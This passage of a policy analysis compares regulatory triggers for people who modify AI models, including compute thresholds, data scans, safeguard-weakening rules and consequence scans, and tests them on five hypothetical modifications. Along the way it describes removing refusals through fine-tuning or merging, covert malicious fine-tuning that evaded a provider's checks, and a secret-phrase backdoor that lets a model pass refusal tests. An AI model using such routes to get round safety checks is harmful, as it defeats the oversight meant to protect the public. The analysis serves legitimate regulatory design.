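Neither the EU ban nor the UK offence depends on what modifiers declare. Investigators can look at a service's adverts, buttons, training images and output. A company that sells fake nudes has to tell customers what it sells, so it can't easily claim a different purpose.

A modifier who improved a model's ability in biology would leave much less evidence of their purpose. A regulator could compare the declared purpose with the model's documentation, prompts and customers. But a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack might want the same improvement, and the regulator could not tell from the weights which of them had made it. A false declaration would probably go undetected unless the regulator found messages or other records that contradicted it.

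Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can look for such records by entering business premises, copying files and demanding access to AI systems, and it can fine companies that give misleading answers. However, these powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Most modifiers use someone else's model, so national authorities would usually oversee their systems. The Brussels Times reports that in late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban.

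### Which data the modifier used

A data trigger would place duties on anyone who trained a model on data about particular subjects. Williams and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning on a dataset that contains chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear data. They think this would target training more likely to raise some risks, but they expect it to be hard to separate data about biological weapons from data about ordinary biology.

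The list of suspect terms in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about 8% of documents. At that rate, a modifier who picked ten similar documents at random would have a 57% chance of including at least one flagged document, and one who picked 100 would be nearly certain to include one. A trigger that covered any dataset containing a flagged document would therefore cover almost everyone who trains on general text.

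Setting a minimum amount would help. A minimum of a million tokens, for example, would cover the 305-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* and exempt a dataset with a few stray papers. A minimum would be less useful for an unfiltered model, because the model would already have the knowledge.

Some harmless datasets would still meet the trigger. For example, a large safety dataset might consist of requests for help with nerve agents, each followed by a refusal. It would contain a lot of chemical weapons data, but training on it would make the model safer.

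The risky modifications that such a test missed would be a more serious problem. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's refusals by training it on ordinary instructions, and *LIMO* raised a model's science score by training it only on mathematics. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code caused broad misalignment, but not when the requests in the data had asked for insecure code. An inspector who looked only at the subject of the data, or only at the replies, could not tell those two datasets apart. In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of the text it learns from, and merging models requires no new data.

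To apply a trigger based on training data, a regulator could ask for the dataset's sources, subjects and size, then scan the files automatically. The regulator can't use the EU's training data summary to decide who counts as a provider, because only providers have to publish one.

It is harder to confirm that the submitted files are the ones the modifier used. Someone could leave out 100 harmful examples and hand over the other 900. For a small run, the regulator could repeat the training and test whether its copy behaved like the published model. Repeating the earlier run with 1,000 examples would take one chip 42 minutes. Training involves some randomness, so the two models would not match exactly, but a large difference in refusals would suggest that files were missing. This only works if the modifier keeps the code and settings, and it would be far too expensive for a run on trillions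 of tokens. A data declaration is therefore easiest to check for the small runs that fall below a compute threshold.

When modifiers use a developer's fine-tuning service, the developer can see the training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to watch for weapons-related data and withdraw access from anyone who uses it. But they cite *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, a 2024 study in which researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. The researchers' method evaded both inspection of the dataset and automatic checks on the model's inputs and outputs.

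### Fifteen criteria compared

The type of data is one of 15 possible criteria that Williams and colleagues assess. The table lists the main strengths and weaknesses of these criteria. It combines the original model's size and training compute into one entry.

| Criterion | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier's organisation | Targets those with most resources; easy to measure | Poor proxy for risk |
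| Control over the weights | Targets those better able to reduce risk; easy to measure | May seem unfair to open models; misses changes made through a developer's service |
| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; modifiers can stop just below the threshold |
| Type of modification | Fairly good proxy when it concerns safety features; easy to measure | Ignores how far the change went; may be too strict; misses new techniques |
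| Compute used | Targets those with most resources; easy to measure | Same as for cost |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More precise than type of modification; easy to measure | Misses small datasets and methods other than fine-tuning |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Targets training more likely to raise some risks | Hard to classify; misses methods other than fine-tuning |
| Gain in capability | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Requires tests on the finished model |
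| Increase in running cost | Probably a good proxy for some risks | Applies only to some methods; known only afterwards |
| Release for open-ended use | May predict how likely harm is | Misses risks from other kinds of release |
| Original model's compute or size | May be a good proxy for risk; easy to measure if disclosed | Ignores the modification |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Turns improvement into one number | Hard to measure and interpret; known only afterwards |
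| Changes the original developer permits | Easy to measure | Covers minor changes to permissive models; encourages developers to restrict changes |
| Original developer's controls | Encourages modifiers to choose models with controls | May seem unfair to open models |

Purpose is not on the list, although Williams and colleagues would have modifiers state their plans when they register.

Most criteria that a modifier can measure in advance are weak proxies for risk, and most of the better proxies can be measured only on a finished model. The main exception is changes to safety features, which Williams and colleagues rate as a fairly good proxy for some risks and relatively easy to measure. They may overestimate how easy these changes are to measure, but their rating explains why they centre their own proposal on safeguards.

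### A rule about disabling safeguards

Under that proposal, a modifier could have duties only if the original model was already regulated. Those duties would apply if the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, "either intentionally or knowingly", however little compute the change used. They would have to register the model, describe the changes and state what they planned to do with it. They would also have to show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had dealt with it, for example by adding new safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

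Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. They also add a backstop for modifiers who have other reasons to suspect danger. For example, the developer may have warned against the change, or the model may have become much better at tasks in a high-risk field. Heavy use of compute could be another sign, and they suggest starting with a very high figure, such as a tenth of the compute that brings original models under regulation. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models, that would be 10^24 FLOP.

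The part about safeguards covers many of the changes that compute thresholds miss. It applies equally to a ten-second fine-tuning run, a direct edit to the weights and a merge, if the resulting model no longer refuses harmful requests.

A rule should refer to "weakening" safeguards rather than "altering" them, since altering could include strengthening. Even then, the rule might cover someone who fixed a model that refused too many harmless questions, if the model also began to answer a few harmful ones. The rule therefore needs to set a minimum amount by which the safeguards must weaken. If a model is tested on 300 harmful requests, a rise from 6 to 9 in the number it complies with after modification could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 6 to 60 could not.

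Some safeguards are also outside the model. CERRE lists changes to input and output filters among the modifications that could alter a system's risk. If a developer runs a filter on its own servers but publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets the model without the filter. These users have not disabled anything in the ordinary sense, and the developer might reasonably remain responsible for choosing to publish the weights without the filter.

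The words "intentionally or knowingly" protect people whose ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident. But they also give modifiers a reason not to test, since a person who never checks the refusals can't knowingly publish a model that has lost them. Requiring a short, cheap refusal test before publication would close this gap. A modifier who found a loss could then try to repair it with a few safety examples, as Guo and colleagues did.

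### Room for safety research

Safety researchers sometimes remove a model's refusals on purpose, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss and Hossain and colleagues did for *TamperBench*. If each experiment required registration and a safety case, researchers would probably run fewer of them, and regulators would know less about the original models.

The simplest solution is to attach the duties to releasing the weakened model or letting others use it, rather than to the change itself. CERRE explains that the AI Act already exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The boundary is uncertain because developers often try out unreleased models on public comparison sites. Under the rule, researchers could still share a model that doesn't refuse requests, but they would have to register it and perhaps limit who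 could download it.

Laws against abuse material can't exempt private use in the same way, because making the images is itself a crime. According to its recitals, the EU ban on systems for child abuse material shouldn't prevent legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence. The UK offence has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the security services and for the communications regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for academic research. A UK government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, describes a separate measure to let organisations test models' safeguards against such images.

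A rule that applied only to released models would miss a criminal who removed a model's refusals and kept the result private. Making the removal itself an offence would legally cover that person, but the authorities would still have to detect a modification that might have taken ten seconds on a private computer.

### Checking whether the safeguards still work

For published models, a declaration that the safeguards are intact is fairly easy to check. An authority or a hosting platform can compare the original and modified models' replies to harmful requests, without needing the training data or a record of the compute. The first test would reveal whether a modifier had simply removed the refusals.

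Intent is harder to establish, but there is often evidence of it. A modifier who advertises a model as "uncensored" or trains it on a dataset that pairs harmful requests with detailed answers has nearly admitted intent. If the dataset is harmless and the modifier denies knowing about the loss, the regulator could warn them and treat continued publication after the warning as a knowing choice.

A modifier could train the model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model would then pass an ordinary refusal test, so the declaration would look true. This would work best for a small group that could keep the phrase to itself. Someone who wanted thousands of strangers to use the model would have to tell them the phrase, and a regulator could read it too.

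## Combined tests, and how five modifications fare under each

A rule that covered only weakened safeguards would apply to someone who removed a model's refusals in ten seconds, but not to someone who left the refusals in place and spent months training the model to hack. A compute threshold is more likely to cover the second modification and miss the first. Some researchers have therefore proposed triggers that combine several facts about a modification.

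### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but also require modifiers to carry out a consequence scan, a structured look at whom the change might harm and how. A modifier would also become a provider if the scan revealed a major new risk, even if the change used no compute. Either condition would be enough, unless the modifier produced extensive evidence to the contrary.

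Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler approaches and rejected both. One treats every fine-tuning run as potentially substantial until thorough evaluations show that the risk hasn't materially changed. This fits the AI Act's focus on risk, but many modifiers couldn't carry out such evaluations. The other relies on compute alone. They like its clarity, but small runs can have large effects, and a FLOP count is no use for assessing filters, system prompts or document retrieval. They think a threshold as high as one third is justifiable if a scan always accompanies it.

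They were responding to the consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines, which they say also covered a modifier whose compute took a model past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. That condition would have closed the gap for models just below the systemic-risk threshold, but the final text does not include it.

A modifier who raised a systemic risk would have to assess and reduce it, while one who raised another significant risk, such as discrimination, would have only the lighter duties. But a copyright policy and a summary of training data, which those duties require, do little to make a biased chatbot fairer. Hacker and Holweg would eventually prefer an intermediate set of duties that requires a proportionate risk evaluation before release for substantial modifications and only a scan and documentation for minor ones.

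### Retrieval, biased data and system prompts

In document retrieval, software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. Hacker and Holweg think a tool that searches an ordinary company archive would normally pass a scan, while one that searches a nuclear oversight agency's files probably would not. They also discuss a factory assistant that relies on outdated maintenance manuals and gives instructions that injure a worker. A scan would reveal a risk of death, but Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to liability law rather than make the builder a provider, because model evaluations might compare the assistant's answers with the same outdated manuals and find nothing wrong. For retrieval, they reserve provider status for potential catastrophes.

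Combined tests are stricter about fine-tuning. A small run on carefully chosen industrial data would usually pass. A run that trained a car insurance chatbot on skewed demographic data might not, because the chatbot could learn to discriminate. A run on news reports would not pass if it led a model to invent criminal accusations against a real person.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, would normally pass too, unless they told the model to do something like produce hate speech or deceive people. Covering prompts would remove an incentive that *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes for companies to steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it. A company that did this could argue that it hadn't made a substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

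A scan that includes prompts and retrieval makes the boundary between a model and the software around it less important. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the confusion over who is a provider to the lack of a clear definition of a model. But including prompts and retrieval also greatly increases the number of people who have to do a scan. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. If three people at each of 18,000 organisations spent half a day on one scan, at an assumed $1,000 per person per day, the total cost would be about $27 million.

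### Doing the scan and checking it

Hacker and Holweg take their method from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which engineers use to find out how a product might fail. For each possible failure, they consider how severe it would be, how often it would happen and how easy it would be to detect. They commonly score each factor from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the scores.

For the insurance chatbot, a team might rate unfair quotes 7 for severity, 4 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a score of 168. Another team might rate help with a biological weapon 10, 2 and 8, for a score of 160. If that team raised its frequency guess from 2 to 3, the score would rise to 240. Hacker and Holweg don't set a score at which a risk becomes "major", so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same modification.

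One recommendation is to replace some of the guesswork by running the same tests on the original and modified models and comparing the results. For the insurance chatbot, a tester could send both models 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If only the modified model treated the names differently, the modifier would be responsible. If the original did so too, its provider would share the responsibility or bear all of it.

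This requires access to the original model, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. If a provider hadn't deposited its model, a new law could require courts in liability cases to presume that the original was at fault unless the provider showed otherwise. Small firms could use a lighter procedure, with templates and codes of conduct, but would remain just as liable for harm.

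The modifier would run the scan and keep the records. Hacker and Holweg don't describe a body that would routinely check them, so a regulator might not look at a scan until something went wrong. A modifier also has reasons to underestimate the risk, since a bad result brings a provider's duties. Under Hacker and Holweg's reading of EU product liability law, a bad result would also make the modifier the product's manufacturer, liable for certain injuries and property damage. But ordinary liability law gives some incentive to be honest, because a careful scan could help a modifier show that it took reasonable care.

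The standard itself could also cause disputes. Hacker and Holweg call a modification substantial if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, but insubstantial if it worsens only one risk while reducing several that matter most for the model's intended purpose. A modification that made a vaccine-design model more accurate and less biased, but also more useful for making weapons, could fit both descriptions. For catastrophic risks, the regulator would need to make clear that improvements elsewhere don't offset an increase in risk.

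### Effects that nobody expected

Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, as a reason for doing scans, but it is also a good reason to doubt the scans. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, a team scanning a plan to train a model on insecure code would probably have listed insecure code as the main danger. Running the same tests on both models would have helped only if the tests included ordinary conversation.

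Scans should improve as researchers publish such surprises and regulators add them to a checklist. For example, it is now known that training on harmless instructions can weaken refusals, so a modifier can include a refusal test. A scan can therefore cover most known side effects, but it will still give poor protection to the first people to use a new method.

A scan of one model can also miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the estimate to other systems that advise on anaesthesia and monitor for deterioration. An update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The monitoring system still sets its alarms using the old pattern of estimates, so it may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

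Developers could make the effects of fine-tuning more predictable by testing whole procedures in advance. The AI Act already does not count planned changes to high-risk systems as substantial. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), American regulators can also approve a plan for retraining a medical device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The paper suggests adding a "recipe card" that states how often a fine-tuning procedure fails its acceptance criteria.

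For example, a developer could repeat the 1,000-example run on the 70-billion-parameter model 60 times. If no run damaged the model's refusals, the developer could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 5%. At 42 minutes of chip time each, the 60 runs would cost about $84. But the result would apply only to similar data and settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

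### Other combinations

The proposal by Williams and colleagues already considers both whether the original model is regulated and whether the modifier knowingly weakened its safeguards or there are other signs of danger. Limiting the rule to regulated models exempts people who remove refusals from a weak model. It would also exempt someone who made an unregulated model dangerous, so the rule works only if regulators keep their list of capable models up to date.

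Aviation regulators also combine the size of a change with its effect. A company that fits new wingtips to an approved aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, and an extensive redesign may need approval as a new aircraft. Minor changes get less scrutiny. This approach depends on someone having approved the original, and the AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models.

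Another option is to combine compute with the number of users. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting the people who use a model directly each month, through a website, app or programming interface, and considering this number alongside compute and capability to decide whether the model poses systemic risks. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* also lets the Commission weigh several criteria, including parameters, data and compute, when it designates such models. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

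Röttger and colleagues didn't design their measure for modifiers, and it suits only some harms. They are mainly concerned with biased or misleading answers, which do more damage as more people read them. The same would be true of dangerous advice from a merged medical model. But a biological attack may need only one user, and Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their measure leaves out people who run a model privately, and they think download counts reflect actual use too poorly to replace reports from the companies that host models. Nobody can count a modified model's users before its release.

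Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a sequence of tests, with expensive safety evaluations only for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. A regulator could use a similar sequence for modifications, but base the threshold for the expensive stage on compute. Everyone who published a modified version of a capable model would run a short refusal test. Anyone who used more than, say, 1% of the original model's training compute would also have to test for dangerous abilities, and any further duties would depend on the result.

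### Five modifications

To compare the triggers, suppose that a developer has published the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. The original training used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so this is a systemic-risk model and the one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The danger level is 60 out of 100 in both biology and cybersecurity. Without its refusals, the model scores 65 in biology and 50 in cybersecurity, and the developer relies on refusals to prevent misuse. Five people or companies then modify it and publish the results:

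- A hobbyist removes the refusals with 300 examples of 200 tokens each, in five passes. This uses 0.000003% of the original compute.
- A start-up merges a medical and a legal fine-tune of the model. Both parents refuse harmful requests, but the merged model complies with most of them. The start-up doesn't know this.
- A student fine-tunes the model on 1,000 mathematics solutions written by another model, using 0.0002% of the original compute. The refusals survive, and the scores for dangerous abilities barely change.
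- A security company uses reinforcement learning to make the model better at breaking into computer systems, which takes 5% of the original compute. Its cybersecurity score rises to 70, and it attacks systems on request. The company honestly says that the model is for testing customers' defences.
- A university consortium trains the model on a trillion tokens in a new language, in four passes, using 40% of the original compute. The model still refuses harmful requests in both languages, and its scores for dangerous abilities don't change.

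The hobbyist's, start-up's and security company's models are therefore dangerous, and the other two are not. The table shows whether each trigger would impose duties and whether the result is correct, a miss or a false alarm.

| Trigger | Refusals removed | Merge | Reasoning examples | Cybersecurity training | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of original compute | No: miss | No: miss | No: correct | No: miss | Yes: false alarm |
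| Change in four abilities | No: miss | No: miss | Yes: false alarm | Yes: correct | No: correct |
| Change in abilities or refusals | Yes: correct | Yes: correct | Yes: false alarm | Yes: correct | No: correct |
| Danger level reached and safeguards fail | Yes: correct | Yes: correct | No: correct | Yes: correct | No: correct |
| Declared purpose | No: miss | No: miss | No: correct | Yes: correct | No: correct |
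| Over a million tokens of hazardous data | No: miss | No: miss | No: correct | Unclear | Yes: false alarm |
| Safeguards knowingly weakened, or other reason to expect danger | Yes: correct | No: miss | No: correct | Yes: correct | Yes: false alarm |
| Compute and consequence scanning | Yes: correct | Depends on the scan | Depends on the label | Yes: correct | Yes: false alarm |
| Compute or number of users, at release | No: miss | No: miss | No: correct | No: miss | Yes: false alarm |
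| Refusal test for all, danger test above 1% of compute | Yes: correct | Yes: correct | No: correct | Yes: correct | No: correct |

The one-third rule gives the right result only for the student. Lowering the threshold to 15%, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, would not change any of these results. Lowering it to 5% would cover the security company but not the hobbyist. For the merge, the table leaves out the interpretation that counts a parent model's whole training history.

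The consortium's result is a false alarm only for the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The consortium trained on a trillion tokens that the original developer never used, so there is a good case for requiring it to summarise that data and adopt a copyright policy.

The table assumes a threshold of 0.5 for the change in abilities, and distances of 0.1 for the hobbyist, 0.3 for the merge, 0.9 for the student, 0.8 for the security company and 0.4 for the consortium. Adding a separate measure of refusals fixes both misses. The student would still have duties, because the measure of abilities doesn't distinguish better mathematics from a more dangerous skill.

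The purpose trigger covers the security company only because the company declared its purpose honestly and the law, as assumed in the table, lists breaking into computers. A company that described the same model as a coding assistant might avoid duties. It is unclear whether the data trigger covers the security company, because the model generated most of its own training text. The consortium would almost certainly exceed a limit of a million hazardous tokens. If 8% of its text contained suspect terms, as in the main dataset for *Deep Ignorance*, that would be 80 billion tokens.

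Under the proposal by Williams and colleagues, the start-up has no duties because it didn't know its model had lost refusals. The security company used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the consortium used 1.2 × 10^25, both above the proposal's suggested figure of 10^24, so both would have reason to expect duties. The consortium might meet them fairly easily by showing that its training hadn't materially changed the original developer's case for the model's safety.

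Compute and consequence scanning gives uncertain results for the start-up and the student. Hacker and Holweg don't include merging in their table of modifications, so the start-up's result would depend on whether its team knew that merging can damage refusals. The student's result depends on whether the training counts as minor fine-tuning, which Hacker and Holweg usually treat as insubstantial, or as distillation, which they say creates a new model and makes whoever does it a provider. Fine-tuning on another model's solutions fits both descriptions. They had in mind a large distillation run that produces a smaller model, so the student should probably be exempt, but the test would need to make this clear.

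The danger-level trigger classifies all five modifications correctly partly because the example uses the same levels to define which models are dangerous. This result also depends on accurate tests. Weak elicitation could make the security company's model look safe, and an English-only refusal test could miss failures in the consortium's new language.

### What it would cost to find out

Modifiers can check the one-third rule or declare a purpose in minutes. Scanning training data for suspect terms is also cheap, at least for small datasets. A consequence scan would take three people half a day and cost about $1,500, not including any testing.

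Measuring the four abilities would cost $90 to $3,000 in chip time for this model, depending on the length of its answers. Generating replies to 300 harmful requests would cost less than $2, and adding 1,000 questions on hazardous subjects would bring the total to under $15. These estimates use the same chip prices and speeds as before and exclude grading.

The hobbyist's model would need little more than the refusal test, because the developer has already published the model's biology score measured without refusals. The same test would reveal the start-up's problem, though someone might also need to check whether merging had changed the model's knowledge of biology. Under the last rule in the table, the student could stop after the refusal test, but a danger-level rule would also require the $15 screen.

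On the earlier assumptions, a full evaluation would cost $60,000 for one risk or $240,000 for all four in the Code. The security company probably spent between $4 million and $17 million on chips, and the consortium between $19 million and $45 million. Even the larger evaluation would therefore add at most 6% to the security company's computing bill and about 1% to the consortium's. If the hobbyist had to pay for it, they would spend over 100,000 times what the modification cost.

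These five cases aren't a representative sample. Most real modifications are probably small and harmless, and the one-third rule correctly leaves them alone.

The last rule in the table would also fail if the student's 1,000 examples taught hacking instead of mathematics. The run would still use 0.0002% of the original compute, so the rule wouldn't require a test for dangerous abilities, and a general refusal test might not reveal what the model had learned. A regulator could require the dangerous-abilities test for anyone who trained on hacking tasks, but would then rely partly on what modifiers said about their data.
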